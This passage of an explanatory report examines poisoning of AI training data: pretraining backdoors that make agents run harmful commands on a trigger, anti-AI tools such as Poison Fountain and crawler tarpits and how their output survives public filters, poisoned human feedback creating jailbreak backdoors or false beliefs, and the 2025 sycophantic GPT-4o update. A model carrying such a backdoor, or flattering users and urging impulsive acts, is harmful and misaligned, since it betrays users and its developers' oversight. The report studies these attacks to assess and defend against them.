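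In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command when it encounters a trigger. Their models were smaller, at 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but went through a full course of post-training to become agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. The success rate for a single attempt could be much lower.

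The attack worked better on larger models. With the more effective trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across the three sizes. The attack still sometimes worked when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned text to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250-document study. This suggests that a fairly small amount of text can sometimes plant even a complicated behaviour, though much less reliably than the larger amount.

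### Why 250 documents would not ruin a model

One person could publish 250 documents, which makes that figure appealing to opponents of AI. But the poisoned models in the experiment wrote normally until the trigger appeared, so the result does not show that a few hundred bad pages can ruin a chatbot for ordinary use. Hu and colleagues found the same with far more poisoned data. On a set of general tests, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% when poisoned and 58.3% when clean.

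Studies suggest that it takes a lot of deliberately bad training data to make a model worse overall. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that making 5% of the data random noise increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 0.2%. Training didn't collapse even at 20% noise.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added documents made of random strings, or real web pages with the words in random order, to a pool of about 670 million tokens. The smallest models got worse. Larger ones recovered most of the lost performance if they were trained long enough, and some benefited from the scrambled pages, which still show which words tend to occur together. In the most extreme test, the model still learned when the scrambled text was eight times the size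 of the original pool.

Offensive text did little harm to ability either. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to a model's training data. The model scored 31.2% on a broad test of knowledge when trained without toxic data and 32.8% when 20% of its training data was toxic. This is weak evidence, however, because guessing on the test, which has four options per question, would score about 25%, so the model had little ability to lose.

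The results for random noise, scrambled words and abuse can't be applied directly to falsehoods. A model can learn to recognise gibberish and keep it separate from other text, but it can't easily do that with well-written falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages said so, although they didn't test this. When they checked pages from a large web archive against exam questions in four subjects, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

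*Layer of Truth* (2025) tested the effect of false facts by continuing to train existing models on them. At first, the models gave the false answers fluently and invented plausible reasons for them. With more exposure, the damage spread beyond those facts, and the models' writing became repetitive and incoherent, though they kept repeating the false claims. However, training an existing model on concentrated false text is very different from scattering the same falsehoods through trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

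The facts that are easiest to corrupt are also the ones that the fewest people ask about. Paris appears as the capital of France on a huge number of pages, while an obscure beetle may appear on only a handful. If 100 documents were enough to corrupt one obscure fact, corrupting a million such facts would take 100 million documents, and most users would still notice nothing.

### How damage grows with the share of poison

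Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) address general damage most directly in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data was poisoned, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

$$D\approx C\,r^{a}$$

Here $D$ is the relative increase in perplexity, $r$ is the share of poisoned data, and $C$ and $a$ are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage falls as the share shrinks. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if $a$ is 1, and a hundredth if $a$ is 2.

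Ordinary theory predicts an exponent of 2 because training leaves a clean model near the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost flat and a small push barely makes the model worse. Halder and colleagues proved this under standard assumptions, but the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers. They suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. In a simplified model they could solve exactly, the exponent depends on a number $q$, which is lower when extreme examples are more common. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the model's size grows in step with its data, and $2-2/q$ when data is plentiful.

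With $q=4$, those exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poison by a factor of 1,000 would cut the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case and more than 30,000 in the second. The theory therefore leaves open how harmful very small shares are. In the researchers' account, the exponent for large language models starts near 1 and rises during training, which would make a tiny share almost harmless. But the link between the simplified model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

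If the damage is proportional to the share of noise in the training data, the 0.2% increase in loss that Ru and colleagues measured with 5% noise would shrink to 0.004% with 0.1% noise. No user would notice that, and at 1,000 tokens per document, 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is still 15 million documents. The table converts the main results to a corpus of that size, assuming the same document length.

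| Effect on the model | Poison in the experiment | Equivalent in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 250 documents, if the number stays constant |
| Gibberish after a trigger, even after post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*) | 0.001% of tokens | 150,000 documents |
| A harmful command after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% of tokens | 15 million documents |
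| A loss 0.2% higher (Ru and colleagues) | 5% random noise | 750 million documents |

The two middle figures are probably too high, because they assume that a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data, and the 250-document study suggests that it doesn't. The share does matter in the last row, because the model keeps learning how to write ordinary sentences from clean text, so adding more of it dilutes the noise. Coherent falsehoods might do more harm than noise at the same share. No study has established how much of a large corpus would have to be false before a chatbot became noticeably worse overall.

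If the roughly 46,000 followers of r/poisonai split the work equally, each would have to produce about 330 documents to reach 15 million, or more than 16,000 to reach 750 million. Software could generate that many pages, but developers discard most of what they crawl. Mohri and colleagues note that one heavily filtered dataset keeps only about 1% of the raw crawl. If poisoned pages survived filtering at that rate, protesters would need 1.5 billion pages online to get 15 million into training. They would need 25,000 to get 250 in, which one determined person could manage.

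### Whether later training removes the damage

Later training could undo some of the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the rate depended on how they had planted it. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Clean post-training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. With the more effective trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. That makes sense because post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it.

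General damage is probably easier to repair. If a model has become worse at grammar, arithmetic or common facts, almost any clean training data will give it practice at those things. The theory from Halder and colleagues also implies that further training partly reverses existing damage, though new damage builds up if poisoned data keeps arriving. False beliefs about obscure subjects may last longer, since later training may never mention them. For example, the biased comparisons in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived post-training. A developer can train the model on the correct answer, but only after someone notices the false belief.

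## The tools opponents deploy and where their output goes

The experiments with planted documents began with the poison already in the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who counted anti-AI actions on Reddit, were also the first to measure what happens to the output of three real tools during crawling and filtering.

### What people on Reddit say they do

The researchers collected every post from 25 communities between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 15 June 2026. Fifteen of these communities oppose AI, four support it, and two host arguments between the sides. The researchers call these 21 polarised. The other four, which include r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, are large forums about AI in general. The team searched all 931,640 posts for 62 terms linked to 46 known tools and actions, which left 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to identify the 3,312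 that described a concrete action against AI. Its classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 378.

This study counts each post as an "action", so somebody who asks how to use Glaze counts the same as somebody who has cloaked 500 pictures. To get closer to what people had done, the researchers also analysed 465 whole threads, including comments, about nine tools. In 108 of them somebody announced a release, and in 57 somebody claimed to have deployed a tool. Some of the tools, such as GPTZero, which detects AI-written text, and robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, don't corrupt anything. The threads therefore contain at most a few dozen claims of deployed sabotage over three and a half years. The true number of deployments is surely higher, because a site owner can install a tool without posting about it on Reddit, and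 many artists gather on X or Discord instead.

The 3,312 actions split almost evenly between polarised and general communities. In the general communities, 924 of 1,634 actions concerned the detection of AI-written text, often in schoolwork, while most actions in the polarised communities targeted crawling or training data, mainly through image cloaks. Not counting Nightshade, only 151 posts across both groups concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from one community, r/PoisonFountain.

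The 25 communities did not include r/poisonai, the source of the rabies hoax. Adding it might not have changed the count much, because the search would probably have missed posts that report a politician's death from rabies without mentioning poisoning or naming a tool. The data also end in June 2026, and new tools keep appearing. In August, *ShieldFont* (Posch, 2026) described a tool aimed at crawlers that ignore robots.txt.

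Of the 544 posts about cloaks, data poisoning and tarpits in anti-AI communities, 58.8% only discussed the tools, 30.7% urged others to use them and 7.5% gave instructions, almost all for cloaks. Supporters of AI were more critical, but they mostly doubted that the tools worked or mocked the people who used them. None of the 14 critical posts in pro-AI communities said that using such tools was wrong in principle.

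The people who post about anti-AI actions are also not especially abusive. About 27% of them had posted something toxic at some point, compared with 11% of all users in the study, mainly because they post more often. After the researchers adjusted for how much people posted and in which community, the odds of having posted something toxic were about 30% lower for this group than for other members. Many of them seem to be hobbyists who swap technical advice.

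### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the main text-poisoning service in discussions of AI sabotage. It generates false text and faulty code on its own server, and website owners serve this material to crawlers while human visitors see the normal site. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before, but Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025.

On their website, the project's members cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them, and say they intend to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. The source also argued that "what's left is weapons" because the technology had spread too widely for anyone to stop it.

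According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project draws on research in which a small amount of malicious data significantly impaired a model. That research gives the project less support than it might seem to, because every poisoned document in the 250-document study taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain produces something different on every request. A commenter raised this objection almost immediately in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quoting the 250-document paper and asking how constantly changing poison could achieve any specific, measurable goal.

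Zhang and colleagues later found that Poison Fountain's output is varied. They collected 2,000 responses, and each error they confirmed by hand appeared in only one of them. Poison Fountain is therefore an attempt at indiscriminate poisoning, which probably requires a substantial share of the training data rather than a few hundred documents. The errors could still add up if a model learned a general pattern from them, such as reversing conditions in code, but nobody has tested this.

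The variety makes the poison hard to trace. A developer can't find more of it by searching for a known false sentence, because that sentence occurs nowhere else. The phrases that recur, such as software licences and the names of real functions, are also common in ordinary code. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't search the web to find out how far the poison had spread.

The project depends heavily on one person. Its developer created r/PoisonFountain in February 2026 and wrote 53.6% of the posts whose author is known and 22.9% of the comments. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each took effect immediately on every participating website, with no work by the owners. The developer can therefore respond easily when filters improve, but if the developer lost interest or the server went offline, all those websites would stop serving poison.

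Website owners also have to trust the developer. One Hacker News commenter warned that a server that passes on the service's output unchecked could host material its owner would never have chosen. The number of participating sites is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found 45 threads about Poison Fountain, and in about 12 of them someone claimed to have deployed it.

Other programmers have built similar tools. Miasma passes Poison Fountain's output on to crawlers, and Slopinator packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where code-writing models get much of their training data.

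### Nepenthes and Iocaine

Crawler tarpits are older and simpler than Poison Fountain. A pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B released one in January 2025 called Nepenthes, after the carnivorous plant. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains that a typical crawler downloads a page, follows the links on it and repeats. Every link on a Nepenthes page leads to another generated page with more such links. The pages are also deliberately slow to load, so a crawler that keeps following the links spends a lot of time collecting nothing useful.

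The text comes from a Markov chain, a program that chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample of real writing. Short phrases often sound natural, but whole paragraphs make no sense.

Aaron B told 404 Media that Nepenthes was partly art and partly an expression of "unadulterated rage" at what the internet and the wider world were becoming. Its website suggests using it to hide a site's real pages among many fake ones. It also suggests using it to waste AI companies' resources and fill their disks with nonsense, which is plainly protest sabotage.

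Iocaine, which also dates from January 2025, began as a garbage generator but is now mainly a defence for websites that crawlers overload, according to its documentation. It sits in front of a website, sends unwanted crawlers into a maze and lets people through to the real pages. The maze contains addresses that no human visitor would have reason to open, so Iocaine can identify a crawler posing as an ordinary browser when it requests one. The documentation still ends with a call to make "AI poisoning the norm". An owner who uses Iocaine only to keep a small server running is closer to someone who blocks crawlers than to a saboteur, even though the crawler receives the same garbage either way.

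To measure the waste, Zhang and colleagues ran their own crawler on an Iocaine maze and on an ordinary website with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests, and the list was growing by more than three addresses with each page. A crawler without a limit would never finish, but limits are easy to set. Someone who claimed to run an AI company said on Hacker News that tarpits like Nepenthes were easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that this was wrong, citing several million lines of server logs.

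*Feeding the Crawlers* (Aaron B. Silvers, 2026) describes a fake company website with a practically endless supply of generated pages. Silvers ran the site as an experiment, not a protest, and did not block or slow crawlers. It answered a billion requests in five months. Silvers attributes about 248 million of them to a crawler for Alibaba's Qwen models, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 33 million to one of Meta's crawlers. The Alibaba figure is less certain than the others because that crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

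So the crawlers of several leading AI companies will download an enormous amount of worthless text from one site, at least if it responds quickly. The companies can probably afford it. GPTBot downloaded about a million pages a day, and Silvers's server produced each one in about a hundredth of a second. It's also unclear whether anybody trained a model on the text, since the companies may have discarded all of it later.

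Tarpits can also burden the people who run them. Qwen's crawler once overwhelmed Silvers's server, and the experiment relied on donated computing power. In an article on ways to stop crawlers, United Nations University mentions the extra electricity and the strain on servers, and warns that a tarpit may also trap search engines' crawlers, which would make the website harder to find. It also says that OpenAI's crawler has reportedly escaped from Nepenthes. This doesn't contradict the other accounts, since a crawler can download many pages before it gives up.

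### How faulty the poison is

Zhang and colleagues collected their 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three members of the team read a sample of 322, about half code and half text. They counted a document as defective if it referred to a function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, made a false factual claim or contained broken logic. By majority vote, they judged 219 of the 322 (68.0%) defective, with similar rates for code (66.5%) and text (69.6%).

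Many of the errors are hard to notice. One program was supposed to save a value if there was one and record a blank otherwise, but it did the reverse. A baseball report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, although the Astros play in Houston. Some technical advice referred to a nonexistent version, 3.20, of the programming language Python. Other errors were cruder, such as sentences with the words in the wrong order. More than half of both the code and the text contained broken logic, and 41.8% of the text documents stated a false fact.

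Annotators found defects in 68% of the documents, so Poison Fountain does roughly what its makers promise, but the figure could easily make the harm seem greater than it is. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much worse that output is than ordinary web pages and code, which also contain many mistakes. The annotators also knew where the documents came from and presumably expected to find errors.

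A single error makes a whole document defective in this count. The typical Poison Fountain program has 130 lines, about twice as many as the typical file in The Stack, a large public collection of real code, so it has more chances to contain an error. But if only one condition is reversed, the other 129 lines may still be good examples of how to write code, and a model trained on the program could learn more that is right than wrong.

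A Hacker News commenter had suggested that developers could ask a small language model whether a document made sense. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by giving six models the annotators' instructions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.92, while the best model agreed with them at 0.57. Three models got the overall defect rate about right but flagged the wrong documents. They were worst at errors that require a reader to follow the whole document, such as broken logic. None of the six was a leading model by late 2026, so a stronger one might do much better, but would cost more to run on billions of pages.

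### What crawlers collected

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material for training data. In Reddit posts and comments, they found eight public addresses that community members said were serving generated material. They downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from these addresses between January and June 2026 and found a tool's output in pages from three of the eight.

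| Source | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own service | 14 | 14 |
| The Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Nearly 90% of the 564 documents came from Nepenthes, a tarpit whose text is nonsense. Poison Fountain, which is designed to damage models, contributed only 14. The home-made tarpit reused the same few pages at many addresses, so most of its captures were duplicates.

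In all three cases, the tool's own developer ran the site. Poison Fountain's strategy depends on other people's websites, and the only independent deployment among the eight addresses had no record in Common Crawl. The other four failed for various reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another relied on the visitor's browser to produce the text, so the archive stored an empty page. The study is good evidence that a public crawler will store such material, but it doesn't show that Poison Fountain had spread through its supporters' websites.

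The total of 564 is a minimum, because the researchers could check only addresses that someone had disclosed. They found another 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had mentioned those sites.

Even with those included, the amount is small. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 English-language items from a network of Russian propaganda websites by November 2025. That is about eight times as much as all the tool output in the study, and DFRLab still calls it "paltry" beside the billions of pages in the archive. Propaganda is also more likely to have an effect, because thousands of articles can repeat the same claims, while a tarpit's pages share no message.

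However, AI companies' private collections could contain far more tarpit text than Common Crawl's public archive does. Common Crawl stored 495 distinct pages from the Nepenthes maze in six months, whereas OpenAI's crawler alone made about 151 million requests to Silvers's fake company in five months.

### What the filters kept

The researchers then tested whether curation pipelines would remove the tools' output. They reproduced four public pipelines, three for text and one for code, and ran the output through them alongside real pages and code.

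The code-filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Nearly all of the poisoned code follows the grammar of its programming language, and it refers to missing software packages less often than the real code in The Stack does. Filtering also barely changed the share of audited code documents from Poison Fountain that were defective, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% among those that survived.

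This is the study's most striking result, but it applies to a kind of training data that the tool's output has not been shown to reach in any quantity. StarCoder2's training data comes from software repositories, not web pages, so poisoned code on a website would enter it only if someone first uploaded the code to a public repository. Slopinator does that, but the researchers didn't measure how much poisoned code was on GitHub or whether any of it had entered a training set.

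Less of the text survived. The table shows how much of each kind of material made it through the three text pipelines, each named after the dataset its developers built with it.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
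| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb removed Poison Fountain's text much more often than ordinary English pages, while C4 removed the two at about the same rate. Among the unfiltered pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Comparing Poison Fountain's text with all the unfiltered pages is misleading, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English and the pipelines discard other languages. This makes Poison Fountain's text appear to do better than the unfiltered pages under two of the pipelines. DCLM-baseline's low figure for Poison Fountain is weak evidence that it detects poison, because it removes nearly everything, including almost 99% of a sample that FineWeb had already accepted.

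FineWeb's result isn't evidence that it can detect false statements either, because one rule about the form of a page accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removed an even larger share of genuine documentation, of which FineWeb kept only 0.3%. Of the 27 audited text documents that FineWeb kept, 23 were defective. That is a slightly higher proportion than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering increased it.

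All four pipelines filter documents mainly by form and don't check whether a claim is true or a program works. DCLM-baseline uses a more sophisticated filter, a classifier trained on examples to recognize good pages, but it has the same weakness. On its own, the classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Poisoned documents from three published laboratory attacks also passed the pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean versions.

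The tarpits mostly failed because their pages don't look like articles. Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no main text, so pipelines had little to keep. Nepenthes produces paragraphs with a normal mixture of words, but each pipeline removed most of them under some other rule. The blogger's home-made tarpit produced equally meaningless text, but its layout happened to resemble that of ordinary articles, so FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%. DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected them all.

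In 11 Reddit threads somebody asserted that this material would get through filters, and in 16 somebody expected filters to remove it. Both groups were partly right. The methods search engines used against Markov-chain spam 20 years ago look for statistically odd text, which works fairly well on Nepenthes. One confident commenter on Hacker News predicted that they would catch most of Poison Fountain's output. But that output is more predictable to a small language model than the real web pages in FineWeb, so a filter that looks for strange wording would tend to keep the poison over real pages.

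The four pipelines are public and date from 2024 or earlier. Companies that build commercial models keep theirs secret and have had strong reasons to improve them, so the survival rates probably overstate how much would get into a leading model in late 2026. The rates are more informative about smaller developers, who often use public pipelines or download the finished datasets.

### One page in a finished dataset

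A page stored in Common Crawl hasn't necessarily been used for training, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in FineWeb, which developers can download and train on directly. The released version covers crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Of the three captured sources, only the Nepenthes maze could have contributed, with 53 pages that Common Crawl collected in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two of the relevant crawls. These parts contained more than 443 million documents and could have included up to 36 pages from the maze.

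The researchers found one maze page in FineWeb. Part of it reads, "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The page's timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so there is little doubt about its origin. Finding one page is consistent with the pipeline test, in which FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, since 3.0% of 36 is about one. This suggests that the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters accurately, though a single page can't confirm the rate precisely.

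If FineWeb's developers processed the six crawls from early 2026 in the same way and the rates held, they would keep about 15 of the Nepenthes pages, 38 from the home-made tarpit and perhaps one from Poison Fountain. Those pages would make up roughly one in 25 million if the crawls are about as large as the two that the researchers searched.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect can only be inferred. Around 50 pages of unrelated nonsense would almost certainly have no measurable effect, because models in other experiments lost very little performance when 5% of their training data was random noise. Poison Fountain's code could do more harm because so much of it passes the filters. But to make a model noticeably worse at programming, its supporters would probably have to upload enough to compete with the huge amount of real code on GitHub, and there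 is no sign yet that they have come close.

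## Experiments on corrupting user feedback

Protesters who rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly face fewer obstacles than those who poison web pages. Ratings go straight to the company that runs the chatbot, whereas a web page has to be collected by a crawler and pass several filters before a model can learn from it. Dishonest raters also have less control, because the chatbot writes the answers and they can only approve or disapprove.

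### How ratings change a chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example conversations so that it replies like an assistant. Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

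The reward model's scores are meant to predict people's choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that half of people will choose each answer. If A scores 2.2 points higher, it predicts that 90% will choose A.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers to a common question and 900 choose the better one. The gap between the two answers' scores that best fits these choices is 2.20. If a saboteur adds 20 votes for the worse answer, the better one still has 900 of 1,020 votes, so the gap shrinks only to 2.01 and the chatbot will behave much as before. But if only three people have compared two answers about an obscure subject, and all three chose the better one, adding 20 votes for the worse answer gives it 20 of 23 and puts it 1.90 points ahead.

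Real reward models generalise from similar questions rather than keeping a separate tally for each one, so honest ratings on related subjects may offer some protection. The example still shows why a saboteur would have more effect by concentrating on a neglected subject, as the theory of coordinated groups also implies. Downvoting everything is the most obvious form of protest but probably one of the least effective, because it gives almost no information about which answers are better.

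### Backdoors from a dishonest rater

Rando and Tramèr tested what a dishonest rater could do to a chatbot's safety training. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In some comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They then trained versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

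The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the smaller model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of pairs, with or without the trigger. When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. It acquired the backdoor only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. An attack limited to one topic, murder, needed 3%. They describe 5% as possibly impractical for a real attacker, and suggest that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest raters often disagree. A dishonest rater also takes no part in the last stage, when the reward model does the scoring.

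The experiment made the attack easier in some ways, since nobody checked the labels and both training stages used the same prompts. Like other backdoors, this one would be of little use to protesters, because ordinary users would never trigger it.

Later theoretical work examines how much feedback an attacker must corrupt under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses attackers who can only reverse preference labels in an existing dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes defences, notes that reversing a small, well-chosen set of labels can work, whereas an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many. Choosing the labels well probably requires seeing much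 of the dataset, which a contractor might be able to do but an ordinary user could not.

### False knowledge from upvotes

The dishonest rater can also be an ordinary user, as in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments by Hilel and colleagues. The attacker gives the model a prompt that sometimes makes it give a false answer, and upvotes the false answer when it appears. If the company trains on those ratings, the model may give the false answer to other people who ask about the same subject.

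The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. The training method, KTO, learns from individual upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of responses. One of the falsehoods was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

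That is a big change, but a model that guessed at random would score 50%. At 51%, the model no longer reliably treated the wag as imaginary, but it didn't reliably treat it as real either. When Hilel and colleagues asked the model what a wag was, it gave its original answer. They had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 ratings to get false answers to open questions, and even then only 16% of the answers were false.

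The attacker's limited access seems to have held the attack back. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the ratings data, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers. So preference training can teach a model falsehoods, but it is much less effective when a user must first coax the model into stating them.

Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. After the attack with 200 poisoned ratings, it left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming questions. Hilel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write such code and the ratings only made it more likely to. If that's right, dishonest ratings are better at reinforcing a model's existing bad behavior than at teaching it falsehoods.

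The number of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their share, as in the 250-document study. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false choices from 34% to 73%. Here too, the clean data probably didn't contradict the poison. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share matters more, but their evidence is that training twice on the same poisoned data had less effect than adding more poison. That doesn't show what would happen if a company added more clean ratings.

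None of this made the model worse in general. Its score on a broad knowledge test stayed at about 60% after the attack with the invented animal. The attack was much weaker under DPO, with reported success of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although Hilel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

The study is good evidence that a company shouldn't train on unfiltered public ratings, but weaker evidence that one person could change a leading chatbot. Even the test with the smallest share of poisoned ratings had one for every 100 ordinary ratings, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could have millions of ordinary ratings. A company could also discard ratings from conversations in which the user's prompt supplied the answer.

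### Telling trolls from helpful users

Microsoft's Tay showed in 2016 that users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from anyone who talks to it. In 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that was also meant to improve through conversation, and its researchers needed a way to ignore people who taught it badly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways to do this.

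Most of their tests used simulated users, each of whom labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its error rate on new ones. The error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filters detect labels that don't fit the rest of the data. They train a classifier on part of the data, use it to predict the labels in another part, and mark a label as suspicious if it differs from the prediction. One filter evaluates each message separately. Another also uses each user's record, removing everything from users with too many suspicious labels and then removing individual suspicious messages from everyone else.

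| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Labelled carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
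| Sent only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped a lot, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Against the ordinary trolls, the best filter caught 83% of the bad labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were actually bad. A company with plenty of ratings can easily do without the good labels lost this way.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because both filters made the classifier worse than having no filter. Ju and colleagues call the users in this row "gaslight trolls". They suggest that this happened partly because nobody in the data had labelled such messages correctly, so the software had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. The example of the obscure subject with three honest ratings has the same weakness.

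These error rates are probably too pessimistic for a large company, which would have far more than 200 labels and would be very unlikely to have trolls as half its users. But the simulated trolls follow simple rules and don't react to the filter.

The researchers also tried their approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers had judged 31% of the public's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, scoring that considered each user's other messages was better at finding the bad ones. This test didn't involve ratings, and the researchers didn't retrain the chatbot to see whether it improved. The test supports the idea of tracking users but doesn't show that Meta had solved the problem that ruined Tay.

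### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In 2025, user ratings helped make ChatGPT worse without any sabotage. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

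OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more agreeable. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, such as fresher data and a different use of memory, so it's unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused.

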